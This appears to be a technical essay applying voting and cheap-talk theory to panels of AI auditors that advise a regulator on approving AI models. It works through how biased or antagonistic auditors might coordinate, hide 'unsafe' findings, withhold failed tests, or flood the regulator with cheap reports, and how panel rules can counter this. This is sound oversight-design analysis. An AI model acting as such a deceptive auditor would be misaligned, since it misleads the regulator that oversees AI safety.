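Some auditors may always want the opposite of what the regulator wants. A rival might gain most if an unsafe model were released and discredited its maker, or if a safe model were kept off the market. Stronger evidence of danger would make such an auditor favor approval more strongly. Economists call these preferences antagonistic, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theorem does not cover them.

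Deng and colleagues describe two earlier studies. Kim and Fey analysed elections with adversarial voters who may abstain. Bhattacharya found the exact condition on voters' preferences under which every symmetric equilibrium produces the *informed majority decision*, the one that most voters would favour if they knew the truth. When the condition fails, at least some equilibria do not produce that decision. Both studies assume that voters act alone, so they cover only what a single voter would do if its vote decided the outcome.

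Voters with the same enemies have a reason to coordinate, and recent work in computer science allows for this. Suppose the auditors on a large panel are each right 80% of the time. If the antagonists reversed their signals, the correct answer would still win whenever honest auditors outnumbered them. The antagonists do better by agreeing to vote "safe" whatever they find. When the model is unsafe, about 80% of the honest auditors vote "unsafe", which is a majority of the panel only if more than 62.5% of its auditors are honest. Honest auditors could compensate by voting "unsafe" more readily, but then the antagonists could all vote "unsafe" and block safe models instead.

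Deng and colleagues prove that majority voting has a sharp threshold of this kind. They study equilibria in which no group of any size would gain appreciably by changing strategies together. If the majority's share is above the threshold, all such equilibria lead to the informed majority decision with high probability, and if it is below, no such equilibrium exists. The threshold depends on the signals' accuracy. In the symmetric case, it is 83% for an accuracy of 0.6 and 53% for an accuracy of 0.95.

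Deng and colleagues construct a mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium. It never needs a larger share of honest auditors than majority voting does, and sometimes needs a smaller one. They also prove, under mild technical assumptions, that when the honest share is below their mechanism's threshold, no mechanism has an equilibrium that produces the informed majority decision. The regulator therefore cannot solve the problem by redesigning the ballot if the two camps are close enough in size.

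It may be possible to stop the antagonists from coordinating. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies voting when only coalitions up to a certain size can form. For each size of majority, it gives the largest share of voters that can coordinate before the good equilibrium disappears. This share stays above zero even as the majority shrinks towards one half, so a bare majority can prevail if the minority can't form large coalitions.

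Suppose honest auditors make up 55% of a large panel, and the antagonists, unable to coordinate, have split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe". The correct answer then gets 66.5% of the votes (0.55 × 0.8 from the honest auditors plus half of 0.45 from the antagonists). A coalition would have to switch the votes of 16.5% of the panel to overturn it. Han and colleagues find that antagonists split like this in equilibrium when the two sides are nearly equal, and all vote the same way when the majority is large.

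These theorems describe what happens as the number of voters grows without limit. A panel of seven will sometimes reach the wrong decision by chance, even with a comfortable honest majority. The point about coalitions is still useful for AI auditors, because an operator can run many copies of one auditor with the same instructions, and the copies then coordinate without effort. The regulator could limit the number of seats that any operator or developer controls, and the theory suggests that this matters more as the honest majority gets smaller.

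### Payoffs attached to the vote

Report-linked payoffs distort votes more as a panel grows, because each vote is less often pivotal. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2016), in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, give the probability that a vote is pivotal under majority rule when each of the other $N-1$ voters is right with probability $z$:

$$\Pr(\text{pivotal}) = \binom{N-1}{\frac{N-1}{2}}\,[z(1-z)]^{\frac{N-1}{2}}.$$

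Suppose an auditor has received an "unsafe" signal and bears the same losses as the regulator, 3 for approving an unsafe model and 1 for refusing a safe one. If its vote is pivotal, voting "unsafe" rather than "safe" reduces its expected loss by 0.63 × 3 − 0.37 × 1, or about 1.53. The auditor would turn down any reward for a "safe" vote up to this amount multiplied by the probability that its vote is pivotal.

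| Auditors | Probability of being pivotal | Largest reward refused |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 11 | 0.026 | 0.040 |
| 21 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

A reward of 0.05 would not change an auditor's vote on a panel of three, but it would on a panel of 11 if the other members voted sincerely.

Voters also make less effort when their votes are rarely pivotal. Bhattacharya and colleagues consider voters who must pay for their signals. If the prior odds are even, signals are 80% accurate and all the other voters do their tests, testing is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.3 times the probability of being pivotal times the value of a correct decision. The limit is about 10% of that value on a panel of three and 0.06% on a panel of 21. An audit organisation that cared only about the decision might therefore skip expensive tests on a large panel, even if nobody had offered it anything to do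 so.

Some payoffs of this sort reward backing the winning answer, whichever it is. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2015) summarises Callander's work on voters who like to have backed the winner. Large electorates of such voters choose the better candidate in an open race, but they cannot fully combine their information when there is a clear front-runner. An auditor that fears disagreeing with the consensus has a similar payoff.

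Midjord and colleagues study experts who face blame if they personally voted for a product that proves harmful. Their example is the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After the blood-pressure drug Posicor led to more than 140 deaths, newspaper articles singled out individual committee members by how they had voted. Such blame punishes only mistakes, and moderate blame would do no damage if a large enough committee could learn the truth for certain. In that case, the probability of approving a bad product would fall towards zero as the committee grows, at the same rate as the probability that a vote is pivotal.

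The result changes completely if all the experts rely on shared knowledge that might be wrong. Suppose current methods miss a dangerous flaw in 1% of the models they clear. An auditor that votes "safe" because these methods cleared a model runs a risk of blame near 1%, however many colleagues it has. Its chance of affecting the decision, though, falls to 0.2% on a panel of 21 and keeps falling as the panel grows. Midjord and colleagues prove that a large enough committee then rejects everything, no matter how small the blame or the chance of shared error. AI auditors that use the same outdated tests would be in this position.

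The data they collected from 174 FDA committee meetings, with 3 to 26 voting members each, fit the theory loosely. In a simple regression, each additional voting member was associated with a 1.3% lower likelihood that any given member would vote for approval. But the FDA enlarged some committees by inviting outside specialists, and if it did so for the more doubtful drugs, members would have been less likely to approve those drugs anyway.

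### How unanimity can help

Breitmoser and Valasek argue that requiring unanimity can correct the problems caused by vote-linked payoffs. In their model, an odd number of committee members share an interest in the right decision, worth 1 to each of them, but each also receives $K$ for voting for one particular option. Before voting, they all report their signals to one another, and they can lie. Suppose the rewarded vote is "safe". Under majority rule, every member would like the others to refuse an unsafe model while it votes "safe" and collects $K$. A member may therefore exaggerate the danger during the discussion to persuade its colleagues to vote "unsafe", then vote "safe" itself.

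With even prior odds and an accuracy of 0.8, their condition rules out an equilibrium with honest talk and informative voting once $K$ exceeds 0.30 on a panel of three, or 0.11 on a panel of 21. Under the unanimity rule, the committee refuses only if every member votes "unsafe". Otherwise, all of them vote "safe" and receive $K$. No member can collect the reward when the committee refuses, so none gains by lying to the others. On the panel of three, for any $K$ between 0.30 and 0.60, this rule has an equilibrium that reproduces the decision of an honest majority. Above 0.60, the members still talk honestly, but because refusing means losing their rewards, they refuse only if all three signals are "unsafe".

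A revised version, *The Value of Consensus* (2017), extends the argument to payoffs that depend on both the decision and the truth, such as blame for approving something harmful. It also reports a laboratory test whose results supported the theory.

The 1998 result against unanimity still holds under its assumption that jurors cannot talk to each other. Their votes then have to convey their information, and the unanimity rule gives them a reason to vote against their signals. Breitmoser and Valasek's committee exchanges its information before voting, so a member learns nothing new from being pivotal, and the vote serves only to make everyone give up the reward together. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) had already shown that, with communication, sincere voting can be an equilibrium under general conditions, and that unanimous verdicts then produce the fewest errors. It reached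 the same conclusion for mistrials, in which a jury that cannot agree either way is replaced by a new one. A regulator could copy this by sending a model to a fresh panel whenever the auditors disagreed. That would require more audits, however, and according to the 1999 survey, a single jury deciding by simple majority makes fewer errors than a mistrial system that needs the same number of signals on average.

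Breitmoser and Valasek acknowledge weak points in the argument for unanimity. Both rules also have an equilibrium in which the members ignore the discussion and all vote for the rewarded option. A single member who votes naively can destroy the benefit of unanimity. The discussion works because the members want the same decision, and if their thresholds differ enough, they have reason to lie even without a reward.

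### Choosing a rule for the panel

When auditors differ from the regulator only in their thresholds, a good choice is a large panel that decides by majority vote, or by whatever other voting share would suit honest auditors with the same signals. The regulator should publish each auditor's interests so that the others know whom they are voting with. Majority rule also works better than unanimity against antagonists, provided that honest auditors make up well over half of the panel and no operator controls many seats. Unanimity would let a single antagonist decide every case where its vote could block the others.

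A panel should be smaller when its auditors are rewarded for voting a particular way. With a reward of 0.05 for voting "safe", sincere voting under majority rule remains an equilibrium on panels of up to nine auditors, and nine sincere auditors are right 98% of the time. Eleven would be slightly more accurate if they voted sincerely, but each would rather vote "safe" for the reward. A regulator that suspects both rewards and differing thresholds has to compromise on size, because a smaller panel reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

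If the regulator requires unanimity because of such payoffs, it must require it for the answer that the payoffs discourage. If auditors fear blame for approving a model, approval must need every vote. If the developer rewards them for voting "safe", refusal must need every vote, so one auditor loyal to the developer could get any model approved. A regulator that refuses by default is unlikely to accept that. It could instead have the auditors share their findings and then let a single "unsafe" vote block approval. Each auditor would prefer that another cast that vote and gave up the reward. But if they all knew the model was unsafe and each stood to lose 3 from its approval, a reward of 0.05 would leave less than a 2% chance that nobody blocked it.

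## When the reports are only advice

A regulator that lets its auditors vote gives up the final decision, which it may have no legal power to do. More often, it will read the reports and then do what it thinks best. Auditors can foresee this, so each will consider when its report would change the regulator's mind and whether it would want that change. As a result, a regulator that keeps the final say can learn less than it would have from a binding vote.

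### A single adviser

Economists call reports *cheap talk* if they take no money or effort to send, cannot be verified and bind nobody. As *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) notes, cheap talk always has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which it conveys nothing. The auditors have no reason to make their reports informative if the regulator ignores them, and the regulator is right to ignore uninformative reports. A more informative equilibrium may also exist.

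Crawford and Sobel began this literature in 1982 with a model of one informed adviser. *Persuading part of an audience* (2019) uses their standard example, in which the truth is a number between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely. The receiver wants to match the truth, and the adviser wants the receiver to be off by a fixed amount. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) explains that, in equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. Suppose the number measures how dangerous a model is, and the developer's auditor wants the regulator's estimate to be 0.1 too low. The auditor can then credibly report only whether the danger is above or below 0.7, because it would be tempted to understate the danger on any finer scale. If it wanted the estimate to be more than 0.25 too low, it could not credibly report anything.

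A yes-or-no decision leaves even less room for informative advice. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2025) shows that a receiver with one fully informed adviser must either let the adviser decide or ignore the adviser, even if the receiver can fix a rule in advance. In the running example, a lone auditor with the developer's threshold of 0.7 prefers approval whatever it finds, so the regulator learns nothing from it and refuses every model.

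### When several auditors report honestly

When there are several auditors, each has its own signal. The regulator cannot expose a liar just by comparing reports, because two honest auditors with an accuracy of 0.8 disagree about a third of the time. It can only hope that each auditor prefers to be honest.

Suppose that all $n$ auditors are honest and have the same accuracy $p$, and that $k$ of them report "unsafe". With a prior of $q$, the weighting rule for honest panels puts the log-odds that the model is unsafe at

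$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + (2k-n)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Let $k^*$ be the smallest number of "unsafe" reports that makes the regulator refuse. An auditor's report then matters only if exactly $k^*-1$ of the others report "unsafe". In that case, an "unsafe" signal of its own means that the panel holds $k^*$ such signals, and a "safe" signal means that it holds $k^*-1$. The auditor is content to report honestly if it would refuse in the first case and approve in the second. Its threshold $t$ must therefore satisfy

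$$\Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid k^*-1) \;\le\; t \;\le\; \Pr(\text{unsafe} \mid k^*).$$

The regulator's own threshold lies in the same range, because that is where the regulator switches from approval to refusal. Changing one report from "safe" to "unsafe" moves the log-odds by $2\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the range has this width regardless of the number of auditors.

With three auditors of accuracy 0.8, the regulator refuses approval once two of them report "unsafe". Auditors report honestly if their threshold lies between 0.10, the probability that the system is unsafe after one "unsafe" signal, and 0.63, the probability after two. An auditor with a threshold of 0.30 is therefore honest. If the accuracy is only 0.55, one "unsafe" report is enough for refusal, and the range shrinks to between 0.19 and 0.26, so the same auditor misreports. Its report matters only when the other two have reported "safe".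 Even if its own signal is "unsafe", the probability is then only 0.26, which is below its threshold, so it prefers approval while the regulator prefers refusal.

Adding two auditors to the panel doesn't change the range, because their reports can cancel each other out, but adding one does, because an even number of signals can balance exactly.

| Accuracy | Thresholds that allow honesty, odd number of auditors (at least three) | Thresholds that allow honesty, even number of auditors |
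|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.63 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| 0.65 | 0.19 to 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.22 to 0.30 |

The rival, with its threshold of 0.05, would misreport on a panel of three but could be honest on a panel of two or four. The developer's threshold of 0.7 is outside every range in the table.

### Partly honest panels

Auditors that fail this condition may still convey some information. In the case with an accuracy of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.30, there is an equilibrium in which each of the three auditors hides about a third of its "unsafe" signals. The regulator still refuses after any "unsafe" report, so an auditor's report changes the decision only if the other two report "safe". Hiding is limited because it makes those "safe" reports weaker evidence of safety. In equilibrium, an auditor with an "unsafe" signal puts the probability of danger at exactly 0.30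 if the other two report "safe", so it is indifferent between reporting its signal and hiding it. The regulator's expected loss is 0.69, compared with 0.67 if the auditors were honest and 0.70 if it consulted nobody.

The gain is larger when the signals are good. Suppose all three auditors have the developer's threshold of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.8. A lone auditor of this kind was useless, but three of them have an equilibrium in which each hides only about a tenth of its "unsafe" signals and the regulator follows the majority. When the other two reports are split, the auditor that reported "safe" may be hiding an "unsafe" signal, so the split is evidence of danger. For an auditor with an "unsafe" signal of its own, this evidence raises the probability of danger from 0.63 to 0.70, which is its threshold. The expected loss is 0.23, not much worse than the 0.17 from an honest panel. This works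 only if the three auditors decide separately.

### When no number of auditors is enough

There is a point beyond which even partial honesty is impossible. Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, studied citizens who sign petitions or join protests to inform a policy maker. He proved that if their individual signals are too imprecise, their information cannot be aggregated however many of them are informed, even if their conflict with the policy maker is small. Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, restate his condition. For auditors with threshold $t_A$, a regulator with threshold $t_R$ and signals that are equally accurate in both directions, babbling is the only equilibrium if

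$$\left|\ln\frac{t_A}{1-t_A}-\ln\frac{t_R}{1-t_R}\right| > 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the auditors lean towards approval and one auditor's report would tip the decision. If it reports "safe", the regulator approves, so the log-odds with that report included are no higher than the regulator's threshold. Removing the report raises the log-odds by at most $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the strength of an honest "safe" report. If the auditor's own signal is "unsafe", that adds another $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so the auditor's log-odds are at most $2\ln(p/(1-p))$ above the regulator's threshold. An auditor whose own threshold is higher than that will report "safe" whatever it has found, and so will all its colleagues.

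The limit is an accuracy of about 0.53 for auditors with a threshold of 0.30 and about 0.73 for those with the developer's threshold. Suppose the regulator consults 1,001 auditors with a threshold of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0.53. If they were honest, their majority would be right 97% of the time. They and the regulator would disagree only if 500 signals were "unsafe" and 501 were "safe", which happens for about 0.4% of models. Yet in equilibrium the regulator learns nothing from them and has to refuse every model.

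In Battaglini's model, the number of citizens is random, following a Poisson distribution, and a citizen may act on a signal only some of the time. The derivation for honest panels has a known number of auditors and tests only whether all of them will be completely honest, which is a stricter condition. With an accuracy of 0.55 and thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30, honesty fails on a panel of three, but Battaglini's impossibility result does not apply because the thresholds are 0.25 apart in log-odds, below the limit of 0.40. Ekmekci and Lauermann show that whenever the gap is below the limit, large populations have equilibria in which the policy maker learns the truth. The limit does not depend on the population being random, since Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, find the same limit with a fixed number of citizens.

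Different prior beliefs can have the same effect as different thresholds. *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy-Making* (Heese, 2026) gives an example in which everyone prefers a high policy once the odds in its favour exceed 1. The decision-maker starts with odds of 9 and the advisers with odds of 1/2, and each signal multiplies or divides the odds by 3. An adviser's report can change the decision only if the other reports divide the odds by more than 3. Even an adviser with a favourable signal then has odds below 1/2, so it advises against the policy whatever its signal. This happens because the two sides' starting odds differ by a factor of 18, which is more than the factor of 9 that two signals can make up.

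Battaglini and colleagues point out two exceptions. If some signals are almost conclusive, the auditors who receive them will act on them, and an informative equilibrium always exists. They consider such signals unrealistic for ordinary citizens, but they may be less so for auditors, who sometimes find a flaw they can reproduce at will. Overconfidence can also make reports more informative. On the panel of three with an accuracy of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.30, an auditor that wrongly believed its accuracy was 0.65 would put the probability at 0.35 in the case that matters, and would report its "unsafe" signal.

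### Why a binding vote escapes the problem

The same 1,001 auditors would be honest if the regulator had to follow their majority vote. As on a panel of three, a vote would matter only when the others were evenly split, so the probability would be 0.33 after an "unsafe" signal and 0.28 after a "safe" one. The auditors' threshold of 0.30 lies between the two, so each auditor would vote according to its signal. The expected loss would fall from 0.70 to about 0.05.

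A binding rule works because it fixes the number of votes that decides the matter. Battaglini and colleagues explain that without such a rule, the policy maker must want to change policy at the tipping point, given what the reports reveal. The evidence at that point is therefore always close to the policy maker's threshold, where a weak signal cannot separate citizens who want to tip the decision from those who do not. If the auditors begin to understate danger, the regulator requires fewer "unsafe" reports, and the auditors' reports again matter only when the auditors prefer approval.

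Promising to follow the majority would not help the regulator if the auditors expected it to break the promise. After 500 "unsafe" votes and 501 "safe" ones, it would put the probability at 0.28 and want to refuse. Ekmekci and Lauermann observe that everyone in Battaglini's model would gain if the policy maker could hand the decision to any one citizen beforehand, though Heese finds that much weaker commitments can be enough.

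### Letting auditors confer

A regulator that keeps the final say could let auditors share their signals in groups before they report. Wolinsky's *Eliciting information from multiple experts* (1999, published in 2002) makes a similar proposal, and argues that a decision-maker can learn more from several experts if it can restrict communication to certain subsets of them.

Battaglini and colleagues work out the effect for protests and test the idea in experiments. Members of a group want the same decision, so they have no reason to lie to one another, and the group acts like one citizen with a more precise signal. As a group grows, the most one-sided set of signals it can receive becomes strong enough to outweigh any given conflict with the policy maker.

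In the example with 1,001 auditors, groups of seven are large enough to report honestly. Suppose each of the 143 groups reports what most of its members' signals indicate, which is right 56.5% of the time. The regulator then does best to follow the majority of groups. A group's report matters only when the other groups split 71 to 71. In that case its members want to refuse if at least four of their seven signals are "unsafe", so the group reports honestly. The regulator makes the right decision about 94% of the time. A single group of all 1,001 auditors would achieve 97%, because the regulator would in effect hand it the decision.

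However, Battaglini and colleagues note that each group behaves as a single player, so the policy maker receives fewer independent messages. This can make a panel worse if its members would have been fairly honest on their own. The three auditors with the developer's threshold and an accuracy of 0.8 kept the expected loss to 0.23 when they reported separately. If they conferred, they would report "unsafe" only when all three signals were "unsafe", because two "unsafe" signals would not be enough to reach their threshold. The regulator would still follow their advice, but its expected loss would rise to 0.44. Conferring therefore suits auditors with weak signals and thresholds close to the regulator's, but it is risky when the auditors are well informed and all serve the developer.

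Experts who care about their reputations tend to repeat what everyone already believes. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2023) find that letting such experts exchange information before they give advice improves the advice when there is little prior uncertainty and worsens it when there is a lot. Letting experts confer is more likely to help when there are many of them.

### Making reports costly

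Reports can also become more credible if sending them is costly. In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, each citizen draws a cost of joining a protest and joins if the expected benefit is large enough. Citizens whose signals favour the protest expect a larger benefit from its success, so they are willing to join at higher costs. Those with low costs join whatever their signals, and those with high costs never join, but those in between join only if their signals favour the protest, which makes the turnout informative. If all costs are positive and spread continuously upwards from zero, the policy maker learns the truth as the population grows, however large the conflict and however weak the signals.

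The same mechanism can still work when there are activists, who file reports whatever they know. Ekmekci and Lauermann give a numerical example that fits a regulator whose auditors can file "safe" reports. The regulator initially considers a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and approves it only if the probability that it is unsafe is below 0.2. The auditors know for certain whether the model is safe, and filing a report costs an auditor 1% of what the right decision is worth to that auditor. Without activists, auditors file an average of 4.6 reports on a safe model and none on an unsafe one, so a single report is enough for approval.

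If an average of 100 auditors also file "safe" reports for the developer's sake, an average of 41.6 informed auditors join them when the model is safe. The regulator approves if it receives more than 123 reports. It then approves about 1% of unsafe models and refuses about 6% of safe ones. More informed auditors file than before because it takes more reports to persuade the regulator. But if the cost of filing rose above roughly 4% of the value of the right decision, the informed auditors would stop filing and the regulator would learn nothing from the reports.

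This sudden collapse is a general feature of the model. In a 2024 version of *Informal Elections with Dispersed Information*, Ekmekci and Lauermann show that as activists make the turnout noisier, its informativeness falls gradually and then drops to zero at a threshold. The drop comes sooner when the policy maker needs more evidence to abandon the decision it would make without advice. If costs are too close to zero and the policy maker's bias is large compared with the accuracy of the signals, the model returns to Battaglini's result. The same problem arises when citizens care too much about the outcome, because they will turn out whatever their signals.

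Battaglini and colleagues doubt that costs help much in large groups. A single report so rarely changes the decision there that anyone with a clearly positive cost stays silent, and anyone who enjoys taking part does so regardless of the evidence. Only people with costs very close to zero still respond to their signals. Battaglini and colleagues add that the impossibility result still holds if costs can take only finitely many values. Ekmekci and Lauermann's theorem avoids this objection because it assumes that some citizens have costs arbitrarily close to zero. Their 2024 version also assumes that citizens care about one another's payoffs, which makes them more willing to take part. An audit organisation that cares mainly about its own fees might not be willing to bear the cost of reporting.

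AI auditors also make it likely that the regulator will be flooded with reports, because an operator that can run thousands of copies of an auditor could produce each report with almost no effort. Ekmekci and Lauermann mention a similar problem for US senators, who worry about automated calls when they judge opinion from the calls to their offices. The regulator could require each report to include something that takes substantial effort, such as a fresh set of tests or a case that a named person has written and signed.

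Auditors should be charged for making the report they lean towards. In the 2024 version, citizens can join a protest for either policy, and if they lean strongly enough towards one policy compared with the policy maker, only the protest for that policy can be informative. When the decision is close, they all prefer that policy, so none of them will go to the trouble of protesting for the other. For auditors that lean towards approval, this means charging for "safe" reports and treating silence as a bad sign.

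A related approach is to make some claims checkable. *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (Cabau and Li, 2022) extends Wolinsky's model and shows that experts can reveal everything if the decision-maker can verify statements in the direction of their common bias. If auditors lean towards approval, the regulator should therefore ask for "safe" findings that it can check, for instance by rerunning the tests, so that an auditor cannot convincingly fake one. Full revelation is still not guaranteed, because the model also has other equilibria that the experts prefer.

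## Setting auditors with opposed interests against each other

Auditors who have seen different evidence can correct one another's errors. Often, though, they have seen much the same evidence, for instance because the regulator gave them all the same test logs. A second auditor then adds no new information and is useful only if its presence changes what the first is willing to report. This is most likely when the two want different decisions.

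### Two advisers on one question

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn, with the second hearing the first's advice. Consulting both is always better than consulting only one if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

The earlier example of a danger scale from 0 to 1 shows why. The developer's auditor wanted the regulator's estimate to be 0.1 too low, so on its own it could credibly report only whether the danger was above or below 0.7. Adding another auditor with the same bias would not help, because it would have no reason to correct an understatement it would have made itself.

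Suppose instead that the second auditor works for a rival and wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. The regulator accepts the first auditor's figure unless the rival's auditor objects, and believes an objection only if the new figure is at least 0.2 higher. If the true danger is 0.5 and the developer's auditor reports 0.5, the rival's auditor would like 0.6 but could only move the estimate to 0.7 or more, so it gains nothing by objecting. If the developer's auditor reports 0.4, the rival's auditor objects with 0.6, and the developer is worse off than if its auditor had been honest.

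This works for any danger below 0.8. Above that, an objection would have to exceed 1, so the developer's auditor could understate the danger freely, and it can credibly report only that the danger is above 0.8. The regulator's average squared error is still only 0.0007, compared with 0.031 if it hears only the developer's auditor and 0.083 if it hears nobody. Krishna and Morgan prove that a single round of advice never reveals everything, but that opposed experts may reveal everything in a longer debate where the first can answer the second's objection.

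The example depends heavily on the auditors sharing the same evidence. If each had its own slightly noisy reading of the danger, the rival's auditor would object to an honest figure whenever its own reading was higher, which would happen about half the time. The example also requires the regulator to take an objection at face value, even though the rival's 0.6 is an exaggeration. The regulator can keep this belief in equilibrium only because nobody ever objects, so it never finds out that the belief is wrong.

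Opposed advisers are much less useful for a choice between approval and refusal than for a graded decision, such as how strict a model's conditions of use should be. Whenever the shared evidence puts the probability of "unsafe" between the rival's threshold of 0.05 and the developer's 0.7, the developer wants approval and the rival wants refusal. Their incentives are the same at 0.10 as at 0.63, so the chance of approval must also be the same, and the regulator cannot learn whether the probability is above or below its own threshold of 0.25.

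### Several questions at once

In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), Battaglini found that advisers can reveal everything they know if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose the regulator scores a model separately for misuse and for accidents, and wants both scores to be accurate. The developer wants each score to be 0.1 too low. The rival wants the misuse score to be 0.2 too high but has no interest in distorting the accident score.

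The regulator can ask the rival's auditor for the sum of the two scores and the developer's auditor for the misuse score, then subtract to find the accident score. Suppose the true scores are 0.5 for misuse and 0.3 for accidents, and the rival's auditor reports a sum of 0.8. If the developer's auditor reports 0.4 for misuse, the accident score rises to 0.4. The developer wanted 0.4 for misuse and 0.2 for accidents, and the true scores are closer to that than 0.4 and 0.4 are, so its auditor does not gain by underreporting misuse. The rival's auditor cannot gain either, because it does not control the misuse score and inflating the sum would only inflate the accident score.

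The general construction lets each adviser move the decision only in a direction at right angles to its own bias. Let $\theta$ be the true pair of scores, $b$ the adviser's bias and $d$ the direction in which its report can move the decision. If the adviser moves the decision a distance $s$ along $d$, its loss is

$$\lVert \theta + s\,d - (\theta + b)\rVert^2 = s^2\lVert d\rVert^2 - 2s\,(d\cdot b) + \lVert b\rVert^2.$$

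When $d \cdot b = 0$, the middle term vanishes and the loss is smallest at $s = 0$, the truth. Two advisers can cover both dimensions in this way unless their biases lie along the same line.

The auditors do not have to be opponents. If one wanted only the misuse score lowered and another wanted only the accident score lowered, both would lean towards leniency, but each would be honest about the score the other wanted to distort. Direct opposition is the bad case. A rival that wanted both scores 0.1 too high would be biased along the same line as the developer. Both auditors would then be honest about how the danger divides between misuse and accidents, but the regulator would again face a one-dimensional dispute about the total.

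The regulator also has to know the biases fairly well. Suppose the rival secretly wants the accident score 0.1 too high as well. Its auditor inflates the sum, the developer's auditor adjusts its own report in response, and if the regulator keeps its procedure, both scores end up 0.1 too high. The reports can also be inconsistent if the scores have limits. A reported sum of 0.3 and a misuse score of 0.5 would imply a negative accident score, and the regulator would have to decide which auditor to disbelieve. Battaglini's theorem avoids this by allowing scores to take any value. If the auditors have separate noisy signals, the procedure wastes some of their information, because the regulator never asks the developer's auditor about the sum.

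### Evidence that can be checked

An auditor can leave out evidence even when the regulator could check it, for instance by rerunning a failed test. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked whether competition between interested parties reveals such evidence.

Suppose an AI model took ten tests and failed three, and the regulator would approve it with at most two failures. The developer's auditor reports only the seven passes. A regulator that knows there were ten tests can count the missing three as failures and refuse approval. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a decision-maker this well informed may not need competition, because its scepticism makes withholding evidence pointless. A regulator that doesn't know how many tests were run sees seven passes out of seven and approves the model. A rival's auditor with the same records would prevent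 this mistake by reporting the three failures. If the model had failed only one test, the developer's auditor would have reason to report the nine passes. When interests are sufficiently opposed, even a decision-maker who takes the evidence at face value can reach the right decision.

The regulator needs to know much less about the auditors' biases here than in Battaglini's scheme. This approach works if, for any mistake the regulator might make, someone who would lose from it has the evidence to correct it. A panel of only developer-side auditors does not meet this condition, because they would all withhold evidence of the same failures.

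A more likely obstacle is unequal access, since a developer's auditor may see internal records that a rival's auditor never will. Suppose every unsafe model has a flaw that an auditor can demonstrate after finding it, and that the developer's auditor always stays quiet. If the rival's auditor finds 80% of these flaws, its silence lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 0.30 to 0.08, and the regulator can approve the model. The expected loss is 0.18, compared with 0.32 from a single honest auditor with an 80% accurate signal, because a demonstrated flaw is never a false alarm. But if the rival's auditor found only 20% of the flaws, its silence would leave the probability just above 0.25, and the regulator would have to refuse every model.

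### Competition between AI providers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply a similar idea to companies that provide AI models. A user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world, and can consult models from several providers that know more about it. Each provider has its own preferences about what the user does. None needs to be aligned with her, but a weighted average of their preferences must come close to hers. If $u_A(a,y)$ is the user's utility from action $a$ in state $y$, and $U_i(a,y)$ is provider $i$'s, there must be non-negative weights $w_i$ adding up to 1 and a constant $c$ such that

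$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and state. The set of all such weighted averages is the *convex hull* of the providers' utilities, so the user's utility has to lie within $\varepsilon$ of it, apart from the constant.

Their example is a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Since every prescription that one company gains is lost to another, the commercial interests cancel in the average and leave the doctor's own aim. (They would not cancel completely if all the companies also preferred some drug to no drug.)

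The providers first commit to *conversation rules*, which fix how their models will respond to anything the user might ask. The user learns these rules and then uses the models as well as she can. The main theorem assumes that a single perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best action the available information supports. Under that assumption, her utility in every equilibrium among the misaligned providers is at most $2\varepsilon$ lower than it would be with the aligned model. Utilities run from 0 to 1, so if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

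To prove the bound, consider any equilibrium. Any provider could switch to the rule that an aligned model would use, and the user would then learn her best action, whichever provider had switched. No provider gains by switching in equilibrium, so the weighted average of the providers' utilities would not rise. That average is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's own utility both before and after the switch, so her equilibrium utility is at most $2\varepsilon$ below what she would get by learning her best action.

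Collina and colleagues also prove the $2\varepsilon$ guarantee for a user who evaluates all the models and picks the best one to consult. This version holds whether or not an aligned model could have led her to the best action.

When a regulator must approve or refuse, and the auditors differ from it only in their thresholds, the convex-hull condition requires the regulator's threshold to lie between the lowest and highest of theirs. The regulator's 0.25 lies between the rival's 0.05 and the developer's 0.7, so with the stakes suitably scaled, the condition holds exactly. Suppose both auditors see the same signal, with an accuracy of 0.8. A developer's auditor on its own could commit to reporting about 65% of its "unsafe" signals as "safe". The regulator would be barely willing to approve after a "safe" report, and its expected loss would be 0.70, the same as if it had consulted nobody. Adding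 a rival to the panel would prevent this. The rival wants fewer approvals, so it would commit its auditor to revealing every signal, and the regulator's expected loss would fall to 0.32.

The same two auditors conveyed nothing about the evidence when their reports were cheap talk. The improvement comes entirely from their ability to commit before seeing the evidence. Collina and colleagues consider commitment realistic for current AI models because training fixes a model's weights before anyone uses it. They expect that models that change during use may need a theory closer to cheap talk. An AI auditor's operator can also undo the commitment, for example by changing the auditor's instructions.

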